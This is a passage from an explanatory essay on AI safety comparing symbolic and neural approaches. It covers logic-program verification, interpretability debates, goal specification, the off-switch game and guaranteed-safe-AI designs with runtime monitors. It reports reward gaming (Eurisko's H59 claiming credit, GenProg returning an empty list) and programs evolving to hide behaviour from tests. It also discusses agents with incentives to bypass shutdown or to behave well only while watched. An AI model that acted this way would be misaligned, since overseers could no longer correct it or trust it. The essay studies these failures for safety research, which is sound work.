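where ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and A can be anyone. ILP systems usually also make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules as false. Edna, an estate agent who likes Lego, therefore counts as unhappy.

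### Checking a safety rule

Suppose a company offers counselling to everyone the program counts as unhappy. It doesn't want anyone to miss out, so it sets a safety rule that the program must never count someone as happy if they don't enjoy Lego. It can check that the program follows this rule by using resolution, a method that looks for a contradiction. Resolution takes two statements, cancels a claim in one against its denial in the other, and joins whatever is left. If nothing is left, the statements can't all be true.

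The learned rule isn't enough for this proof, because it gives one way of being happy without excluding others. The closed-world assumption supplies the missing half. Since the program has no other rule about happiness, anyone who is happy must be a Lego builder and must enjoy Lego. Now assume that someone, say Zoe, breaks the safety rule:

1. Zoe is happy. (assumed)
2. Zoe does not enjoy Lego. (assumed)
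3. Any given person either is not happy or enjoys Lego. (from the program)
4. Zoe enjoys Lego. (from 1 and 3, which cancel on "happy")
5. Contradiction. (from 2 and 4)

Zoe could be anyone, so the proof covers people the system has never come across.

A different safety rule, that no estate agent may count as happy, fails the check. If Zoe is a happy estate agent, she must also be a Lego builder who enjoys Lego, and nothing in the program prevents a person from having two jobs. The failed proof shows the company this gap. The company can then add "and A is not an estate agent" to the program's rule for happiness, or add the fact that nobody has two jobs, if that is true.

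### Six properties compared

*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) compares ILP with deep learning on six safety-related properties. It concludes that ILP could have many of them in the fields that suit it.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) makes requirements easy to specify, because a user can write them in logic and add them to the background knowledge. Most methods for training neural networks only penalise violations. But ILP systems that tolerate errors in the data don't strictly enforce requirements given as examples, and some search methods miss solutions that exist. Some requirements are also very hard to write in logic. In computer vision, for instance, hand-coded concepts did worse than learned ones.

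ILP is also robust to changes of wording. Renaming things or repeating an example doesn't alter the learned rule, although the order of the examples can determine which of several valid rules a system finds first. Changing what an example means can change the rule. If Claire were happy, the simplest rule would be that everyone who enjoys Lego is happy, and Edna would count as happy too. Neural networks often barely react to small changes, but they are vulnerable to changes designed to fool them.

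Users of ILP have more control over inductive bias than designers of neural networks do. They can limit the length of the rules and choose which relations may appear in them. Network designers choose the architecture, but researchers don't understand well why training produces one solution rather than another. The limits in ILP can be too strict, however. A limit of one condition per rule would exclude the correct rule about Lego. A user who tailors the limits closely enough has also practically written the rule by hand.

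Verification is NP-hard for logic programs as well as for networks. In practice, though, resolution often makes it easy to check what an ILP system has learned, as with Zoe. How hard checking is depends heavily on the logical language. Datalog limits what a program can express so that a computer can always work out what follows from it, whereas Prolog can express any program and offers no such guarantee. Leech and colleagues note that one richer class of requirements can be checked, but that doing so can take doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n) steps for a problem of size n. That is about 4 billion steps at size 5 and 18 billion billion at size 6.

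People can edit a logic program by adding or removing rules, and the effects are easier to predict than those of editing a large neural network. The early survey *Inductive Logic Programming* explains that, in pure logic, adding a rule can only widen what the program covers, and adding a condition to a rule can only narrow it.

For transparency, the last of the six properties, Leech and colleagues rely partly on an experiment with people. They also caution more generally that ILP performed far worse than networks on almost all tasks.

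### Can people use the rules?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a test for learning systems. A system passes if its explanation of what it has learned helps people do better than they would by studying the same data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first system to pass, in 2018.

Students in the study had to classify reactions in an invented chemistry. The hidden rule was the definition of a grandparent, with meaningless names in place of the family relations. Of 22 students who tried to work it out from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on a test, then 5.2 on a similar test after seeing the rules that an inductive logic programming system had learned. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but another group, which saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.3.

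The main experiment had 43 participants. Leech and colleagues give the number as 16, which seems to be the size of a pilot study. Both numbers are small, and all the students had a background in logic and Prolog.

Later results are more mixed. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used ILP to learn a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out about half the possible causes. Language models turned the learned programs into plain English explanations. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated these above the templates that experts had written for earlier studies. But people who read the language models' explanations did no better than people who learned without explanations. Short explanations by an expert helped only people who were already doing fairly well. Ai and colleagues call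 these results exploratory, and add that in earlier studies, explanations did harm when absorbing them took more effort than doing the task.

So a program can be perfectly readable, and come with a fluent explanation, without people learning to use it.

### How much of the meaning is in the names?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more fundamental objection in 2022, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He starts from a standard diagram of causes. The season affects how much it rains and how often people use a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram seems very easy to read. But the names play no part in the calculations, so random ones would do just as well:

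| With the usual names | With random names |
|---|---|
| season → sprinkler | vop → tiz |
| season → rain | vop → kel |
| sprinkler → wet sidewalk | tiz → mub |
| rain → wet sidewalk | kel → mub |
| wet sidewalk → slippery sidewalk | mub → dax |

The right-hand column still shows that only mub affects dax directly, so holding mub fixed would stop the other variables from affecting dax. It also shows that tiz and kel will probably vary together, because both depend on vop. But it doesn't show what dax is. Dax could be a slippery sidewalk, which people want to prevent. In another of Wentworth's examples, the season affects room temperature and exercise, both of these affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. The arrows are the same, but dax is now how much he gets done, which people want to increase.

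For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a system's internal parts to things in the world, for example by finding a unit in a network that reliably responds to trees. A symbolic system may have a part called "tree", but the name is no evidence that the part reliably tracks trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking a unit in a network. He suggests we might be lucky that neural networks are the more successful approach, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled unit means.

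Muggleton and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. In a test with family relations, students understood programs better when the relations had familiar names such as "mother" rather than codes. But the chemistry students could apply a rule full of meaningless names, so the rule's structure also helped.

### What happens in hybrids

Wentworth's problem also occurs in hybrid systems. Suppose a network labels what is on the road, and a written rule stops the car if the labels include a pedestrian or a red light. If training checks only whether the car stops at the right times, the network can swap the two labels without causing any errors. An engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights but must stop for people. The ambulance will stop at red lights and drive on when someone is in the road, even though its written rule is correct and anyone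 can read it.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls such errors reasoning shortcuts, and warns that hybrids can make them even when they perform almost perfectly on their task. People are also likely to assume that the concepts mean what their names suggest. This helps explain why Leech and colleagues found that current ways of combining networks with logic tend to lose ILP's safety advantages. A proof about the rules still holds, but it relies on inputs from the neural network, which nobody can verify in the same way.

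### Fewer parts and chosen parts

Wentworth's critics reply that his title goes too far. One commenter on his post argues that it would be a big advance if researchers discovered that a network was reasoning over a large diagram of causes, even if they couldn't name anything in the diagram. Someone who builds the diagram directly knows that structure from the start.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the post makes "a true and important point", replies that size also matters. If a task takes 5 unlabelled numbers in a symbolic or probabilistic model and 5,000 in a network, the network is obviously harder to understand. Byrnes finds it plausible that networks generally need more parts than such models.

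A researcher in probabilistic programming, in which people write models of uncertain processes as programs, replied that people choose the building blocks in program synthesis, so a learned program consists of parts whose meaning they already know. One such system learns programs that generate handwritten characters. Language models may also be able to suggest names for any parts the system invents. The researcher also pointed to large symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator, that people built and can still work with even if no single person understands all of either one.

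These are good replies about existing systems, but people designed game engines piece by piece, and a system that could do most human tasks would have to learn most of what it knows. Another commenter argued similarly against Wentworth that symbolic models seem readable largely because people usually build them by hand instead of training them. If so, much of the advantage would disappear once a symbolic system learned as much as a network does.

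### Byrnes's middle position

Byrnes expects this to happen at the scale of AGI. A model of the whole world would have to include the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and which inequality to try in a given kind of maths problem. He thinks such a model might be a billion times more complicated than a program for handwritten characters. Nobody knows how to put English names on the hunches of a great physicist, and a system would need many such concepts.

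If the network needed a quadrillion parts and the symbolic model a trillion, the symbolic model would be easier to read in some sense, but people couldn't really read either. Byrnes concludes that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for AGI, unless interpretation methods improve dramatically. He would consider the symbolic route to be in serious trouble, and networks in even worse trouble.

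*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that deep learning has little to do with why today's models seem unreadable, and that a more readable approach is probably not possible.

Nobody has built a symbolic system that learns at the scale of a language model, so any answer is a prediction. The argument that size alone would make such a system hard to read seems right, though limited. Someone reading one of Cyc's 30 million rules every minute during ordinary working hours would need about 250 years, and people wrote those rules to be readable.

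### Three kinds of transparency

Much of this disagreement comes from using "transparent" for three different properties.

One is readable syntax, which means a person can take any single rule and work out what follows from it. Symbolic systems have this at any size, although reading a rule may take specialist knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić give an eight-condition rule from drug design as an example. Under it, one drug is more active than another if, among other things, the group of atoms at a certain position is less flexible. A chemist can examine and criticise that rule, but no weight in a network can be read that way. Readable syntax also lets an auditor trace a decision back through the rules after something has gone wrong.

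Another is known reference, meaning that each name stands for the right thing in the world. Symbolic systems have this only where people define the names and check the data behind them. For example, a lender's record of a "missed payment" may be the result of the bank's own mistake. Concepts that a system invents have no guaranteed meaning, and neither do the outputs of a neural network that handles perception in a hybrid system.

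Predictability is a separate property. It means that a person can tell what the system will do in a new situation, and even short programs don't always have it. When Muggleton and colleagues gave students a short definition of an ancestor that refers back to itself, since a parent of your ancestor is also your ancestor, only 32 of 78 could say what it defined. Deep Blue's programmers could read every line of their program but couldn't predict its moves. A proof like the one about Zoe gives a more limited kind of prediction, that the system will never break a certain rule. Leech and colleagues are right that this kind is often easier to get from a logic program.

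Knowing what a system's symbols refer to and predicting what it will do matter more for safety than being able to read its syntax. Symbolic systems make this possible only when they are small or when people have defined and checked their parts. Leech and colleagues accordingly suggest a modest role for ILP. People would supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and ILP would turn them into a short set of rules. People could read, correct and sometimes verify these rules before passing them to a more capable system, such as a network, which might itself be too large to understand.

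## Would a written goal be the right goal?

A goal that anyone can read may still be the wrong one. Writing it down avoids one weakness of trained networks, which can learn a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. But someone has to choose the words or formula, and a system that follows them exactly will also follow any mistakes in them.

### The broom and the cauldron

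Nate Soares illustrates this with Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares turns the scene into a program. Mickey starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score:

- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty

The program predicts the average score each of the broom's possible actions would bring and picks one whose predicted score is high. Nothing in the program is hidden, but the broom keeps fetching water until the cauldron overflows.

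Part of the problem is that Mickey's written goal leaves out much of what he wants. Soares's fuller version includes −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if the result is funny, and a lot more. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Soares quotes, makes the more general point that if a score depends on only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes.

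The rest of the trouble comes from maximising an average. Even a job as modest as filling one cauldron has no natural end for the broom, which can never be quite certain that it has finished, because the cauldron might leak. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and another round of buckets would raise this to 99.95% but bring a 5% chance of a flood. The fuller function would lower the average score by about 0.5 for the extra round, because a flood loses 10 points. But the broom uses Mickey's function, which ignores the flood and adds 0.0005 for the extra round, so it fetches the water.

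Mickey could add a penalty for floods, and then for each other problem he thinks of. He might also want a button that suspends the broom, and give the broom a score of 1 for being suspended when the button is on. If the broom expects to fill the cauldron only 90% of the time, it now does better if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. Taking 0.1 off the score for suspension removes that reason, because the broom's expected score is then 0.9 whether or not the button is pressed.

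This function also removes any reason for the broom to keep the button working. Soares says such a broom acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it would accept an update that deleted the button's code. He wanted a function that let an operator suspend the broom, gave the broom no reason to influence whether the button was pressed, and gave it a reason to protect the button. At the time of his talk, nobody had found one.

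### A rule that took the credit

By the early 1980s, real programs without any neural network were doing things similar to what the cartoon broom did. Lenat's Eurisko stored its rules of thumb, or heuristics, as readable entries. Each entry had a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which was supposed to reflect how useful it had been. Some heuristics could create or change other heuristics, so the program could improve its own rules.

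H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that he examined it excitedly but could not see what was so good about it. He then watched it run and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, writes that H59 had, in effect, "learned how to cheat".

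Readable rules helped Lenat establish exactly what H59 was doing, which no one could do for a network by printing out its weights. But reading the rule wasn't enough at first, and he had looked at it only because its score was so high. Preventing a repeat was harder, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't change.

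Eurisko also exploited rules that other people had written. It designed the winning fleets for a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, working from over 100 pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew for the ship to keep fighting as before.

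Lenat didn't mind, because he wanted to win the tournament, not design a real navy. He had expected loopholes, since any 100-page model of the real world is bound to be incomplete. This suggests that making a written goal longer would not be enough to make it safe.

### An empty list

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in a task simple enough to specify completely. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes variants of the code, runs them on human-written tests, and breeds from the variants that pass the most tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

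A full specification of sorting needs just one more condition, that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input. The empty list then fails. Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring or bans on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

An explicit goal can work very well for sorting, where two conditions cover everything and anyone can check them. Nobody has a complete list of conditions for running a household or treating a borrower fairly, and much of what people would want from an AGI is closer to these tasks than to sorting.

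### When the words lose their meaning

Even a complete goal depends on some description of the world. Decision theorists' agents predict and judge outcomes using an ontology, the set of things and states in their model of the world. When an agent improves its model, its goal may no longer refer to anything in it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem. In one example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it no longer has any obvious way to score a state of the world.

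De Blanc works through a much smaller case, in which an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand on the rightmost square. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To carry the goal over, de Blanc matches the new squares to the old ones. A program searches for the matching under which each model best predicts the other. If we translate a new square into an old one, make a move in the old model and translate back, we should land where the new model predicts. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. The best of ten runs gave this:

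| New square | Matching old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, at about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old goal gave a score of 1 to old square 4, so the translated goal gives 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the rest, which is clearly what the programmer would want.

But suppose the goal had been to stand on the second square. The same table would give a score of 1 to new square 2 and about 0.5 to new square 3. Whether those scores are right depends on why someone wanted the agent there. If the agent was meant to guard a door beside square 2, square 3 should score 0. If it was meant to stay near the middle, square 3 is now the better place. The written goal doesn't include the reason, so improving the matching can't recover it.

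De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's inputs and possible actions stay the same. A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, since those don't change when the model does. But the programmer cares about the temperature, and an agent whose goal depends only on the reading might tamper with the thermometer.

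A change in an AGI's model of the world is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write its goals by hand. Programmers can score the states of a model only if they understand it, which usually means that they designed it, and an agent limited to their model wouldn't be very powerful. People somehow cope with such changes. For example, they still want a warm house after learning quantum mechanics. De Blanc suggests finding out how they do it.

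### Goals inside a program that a search has found

Instead of writing a whole AGI by hand, a developer could write only the specification and have a computer search for a program that meets it, as DreamCoder does on a small scale. But then nobody would have chosen the goal that the resulting program pursues.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the search that produces a system the base optimizer. Most systems it produces aren't optimizers themselves. A network that labels pictures, for example, comes from a search for low error, but it doesn't search for anything when it runs. Some systems, though, may search for actions that score well on an objective of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer, and warn that its objective may differ from the base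 optimizer's.

Their paper is about machine learning, which searches over a model's parameters, but its argument also applies to searching over symbolic programs. Suppose a company wants a delivery robot and searches for a program that reaches the depot on 100 test maps. The search is likely to find a planner that computes the shortest route to a target, because such a program would do well on the maps, while a fixed list of turns would fail on most of them.

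Suppose every depot on the test maps has a blue door. A planner that targets blue doors will then pass every test that a planner that targets depots passes. If blue doors are easier to define, its program will also be shorter, and a system like DreamCoder favors short programs. On a street where the houses have blue doors, a robot using this planner will take the shortest route to the wrong address and deliver there. The robot has the same fault as the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, even though the robot doesn't use a neural network.

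An engineer could probably spot "blue door" in 20 lines of code, but not in a program too large to read. Soares raises a related worry that even if a large system has a safe overall goal, a part built to save memory, for example, could pursue its own objective in ways the designers hadn't noticed.

More testing may not help, because a search can also select programs for how they behave during tests. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He put each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

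Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Some tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to do those tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment.

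Ofria's programs hid their speed because he had deleted every program that showed it, almost certainly not because they were planning anything. Searching for a safe program by discarding those that fail a safety test could likewise leave programs that hide unsafe behavior.

### Leaving the goal uncertain

Mickey's broom treats its utility function as certainly correct, so it treats an attempt to stop it as just an obstacle. Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to do what people want but isn't sure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a machine would let someone switch it off.

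In the game, a robot has thought of something to do but doesn't know how good it would be for the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. Being off is worth 0. Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the human, with equal chances, and the human knows which:

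- Act at once: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the action and wait: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Waiting is best because the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. It beats acting at once by an average of 4 points because it avoids a 50% chance of losing 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

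Soares's fix only made the broom indifferent to the suspend button. Here the robot has a reason to keep the switch working, because someone pressing it is evidence that the action was a mistake.

The result depends on how sure the robot is and how reliable the human is. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice at some fixed rate, whether the action is good or bad. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.) With the same payoffs of +10 and −8, the figures are:

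| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is 99% sure will bypass anyone who makes mistakes more than about once in 125 decisions. Sometimes this is right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a wrongly confident robot would treat its owner the same way.

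A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, get the information from that source, and then decide for itself.

Later work has extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. It treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task the robot is helping with.

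Uncertainty about the goal seems a clear improvement on a fixed utility function, but the designer must still specify which goals the robot considers possible and how people's actions reveal them. If none of those goals accounts for a flooded floor, the robot has no good explanation for why a human would stop it from fetching water, and it may conclude that the human has made a mistake.

### Would a learned goal be safer?

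Some critics argue that systems which learn what people mean are safer than ones that reason from a stated goal. Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. In a 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore objected that this kind of story assumes a particular design, a logical machine that follows a literal statement to its conclusion whatever else it knows.

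Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* explains the argument by imagining how programmers would train such a machine. They ask it to put a red block on a green one, then turn off the lights, then write a sonnet and discuss its first line. It can't do these things without knowing a lot about what the programmers mean. A machine that took "make people happy" to mean putting them on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

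Sotala had defended the stories in earlier work with MIRI. He agrees that the drip is unrealistic, though he denies having assumed any particular design. He still holds that an AI can do great harm without hostility, by not caring about something that people value, as builders don't care about the ants under a new house. But he gives up the claim that even the most careful developers would very probably fail to give an AI the right values. One reason is that learning programs trained on fairly simple language tasks turned out to pick up a lot about the world as a side effect.

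He replaces it with a weaker claim, that human values are harder to "learn and internalize" than most other concepts. Internalising them is the difficult part, because a system can learn that certain behaviour is rewarded while people are testing it, then drop the behaviour once they can no longer enforce it. Sotala describes meeting someone with no emotional empathy who, until rather late in life, had believed that crying was a deliberate tactic for getting sympathy. This person had been socially successful, even charismatic, despite being completely wrong about why other people behaved as they did.

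Developers can't avoid this by making every value permanent, either. The invention of the aeroplane forced people to rethink what it meant to own land, and an AI that treated the old property rules as permanent would have failed to adapt. But an AI that treats all its values as means to something else may discard some that people wanted it to keep.

Large language models have made Loosemore's case much stronger. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. If so, specifying human values was proving much easier than MIRI's older arguments suggested. Nobody would have to list every term of Mickey's utility function, because GPT-4 can already tell that he doesn't want a flood. Barnett claimed only that GPT-4 can identify human values, not that it cares about them.

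The usual reply is that knowing values isn't the same as having them. Mickey's program shows the difference because one part predicts what will happen and another scores it. If we gave the predicting part perfect knowledge of Mickey's wishes, the broom could foresee that he would be furious about the flood and run for the button. But a full cauldron would still score 1, so the knowledge would only help the broom get to the button first.

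Barnett's supporters can answer that we should put the knowledge in the part that scores outcomes, by using a language model there. This would be far better than Mickey's two lines, since the model would give floods and deaths low scores without anyone having to list them. But the broom would then search for whatever the model scores highest, including outcomes it scores highly by mistake, just as GenProg found the empty list. A more powerful search is more likely to find such mistakes.

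Some evidence also suggests that models don't act on the values they express. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 4,335 tasks in which values conflict. In one comparison, four mainstream models faced the same conflicts twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks to carry out, and their priorities differed strikingly between the two. A model's good answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when carrying out a task. The comparison doesn't show which set of priorities is closer to what a model really values, if it values anything.

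## Can a system be proved to stay within written limits?

A developer who can't write down everything people want may still be able to write down a few things a system must never do. Mickey couldn't list everything he cared about in the workshop, but he could forbid the broom from pouring water on the floor. A separate program could check each action against that limit before the broom acts, and the limit gives the broom nothing to maximise.

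In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs that rely on such checks. They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance about powerful systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Bridge builders once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% a decade.

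### A world model, a specification and a verifier

By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that produces a proof that the system meets the specification under that world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it fails to.

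The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should be conservative. The specification should reflect how much risk society will accept. Ideally, people would decide that level together.

In the formal version, π is the system's policy, which picks an action given everything the system has observed and done so far, and m is the world model. The specification, ψ, gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the system never breaks a limit. The verifier, V, calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls in a permitted range, such as above 0.999.

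Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the paper ranks the options by how much safety they would give if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
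| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches automatically for inputs that cause failures | A proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

For strong guarantees, the verifier must reach level 8, where it can at least calculate how many possible cases it has not yet covered. Specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI are at level 2, and a written constitution for a language model probably belongs there too.

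The definition doesn't restrict where the policy comes from. It can be a neural network that nobody can interpret, because the verifier can check each action the network proposes. This avoids the need to prove anything about billions of weights, which is still far out of reach. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore closer to a hybrid than a rival to neural networks, since a network can propose actions and an explicit checker can block them.

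Checking proposals may also be easier than reading the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than the skill of a strong player, so a readable model of the game is easier to write than a readable version of the player. Dalrymple and colleagues think the same may be true of much of the world, but say that only experience in each field can show whether it is.

### A heater with a limit of 50 degrees

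Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a room for drying timber, which must never go above 50 degrees. Every minute, the network picks a control input, the number of degrees it wants to add or remove. The world model is one line:

next temperature = current temperature + control input + disturbance

The disturbance stands for sunshine, draughts and everything else that affects the room. The model assumes only that the disturbance never exceeds 1 degree in either direction.

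If the room is at 47 degrees, the highest possible temperature a minute later is 47 + input + 1. This stays within the limit as long as the input is no more than 2:

| Control input | Lowest possible temperature | Highest possible temperature | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 48 | pass |
| +1 | 47 | 49 | pass |
| +2 | 48 | 50 | pass |
| +2.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 | reject |
| +3 | 49 | 51 | reject |

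The verifier is designed to reject +2.5 even though the room would break the limit only if the disturbance exceeded half a degree. A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't. If real disturbances never exceed 0.6 degrees, the heater's model overstates them, but every proof based on it still holds. The only drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe inputs, such as +2.3.

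The verifier also has to check that the system can always get back to safety, because an input can pass the check for the next minute and leave no permitted input after it. For example, an input of +2 may bring the room to 50 degrees, where only inputs of −1 or lower will pass. If the room has a heater but no way of cooling, the network then has no permitted input, and the temperature could reach 51 even with the heater off. A fan that removes 1 degree a minute would be enough, because it cancels the worst disturbance the model allows. Without the fan, no guarantee lasts long, because even with the heater off, a room at 47 degrees could warm by 1 degree a minute and reach 51 in the fourth minute.

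A guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the engineers can show only that the risk of breaking the limit is at most 0.001 in any one minute. The risk of at least one violation in ten minutes can't be more than the ten separate risks added together:

10 × 0.001 = 0.01

This holds even if violations tend to cluster. Dalrymple and colleagues give a slightly tighter formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With the same numbers, this lower bound is 0.999^10, or about 0.99004, so the risk over ten minutes is at most 0.00996.

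### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose someone leaves a furnace door open next to the room, and the disturbance rises to 1.4 degrees a minute. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this room.

A runtime monitor can catch this by comparing each temperature reading with the range the model allowed. If the room was at 45 degrees and the input was +1, the reading should be between 45 and 47. A reading of 47.4 means an assumption has failed, so the monitor switches control from the network to a fallback controller, a simple program that turns the heater off and the fan on. The room would still warm by 0.4 degrees a minute, but that leaves six minutes for someone to close the door.

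Monitoring helps only if the system can survive the first unexpected event. With the room at 47 degrees and an input of +2, the open door would take the temperature straight to 50.4. A wider safety margin would prevent this but cause more refusals. The fallback also has to suit the machine. Turning off a heater is usually safe, but turning off a moving car's controller isn't, so the car needs a backup that can stop it.

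### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro contributed to the 2024 paper, which presents guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio of methods. Their earlier paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), makes the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee safe and controllable AGI. They reason that a system can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

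One proposal is to have AI discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A global standard would require powerful hardware to run only such code. If a terrorist group tried to make a virus, the AI design program would not produce it without a proof that it was safe for people. DNA synthesis machines and delivery drones would also require proofs, so the attack would fail at every stage.

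People wouldn't have to understand these proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says a complete proof checker for one formal language takes only 350 lines of Python. A person can read those lines and then use the checker to check a proof too long for anyone to follow, even one from an untrusted AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Networks would help find the algorithms, which would then run as ordinary verified code. In a small trial described in Tegmark's talk, he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then examined the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and they proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly.

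The trial is encouraging, but addition is close to the most favourable case possible, since mathematicians already know exactly what it means to add correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, gives an example of where this approach might reach its limit. A physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their mother. If much of a network's ability can't be written down either, the verified replacement will do less than the network could.

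Whether proof is the "only path" also depends on what counts as a guarantee. If only a proof counts, the claim is true almost by definition. It doesn't follow that people can write the specifications such proofs would need, or that systems without proofs will be unsafe.

### Is a proof about a model worth having?

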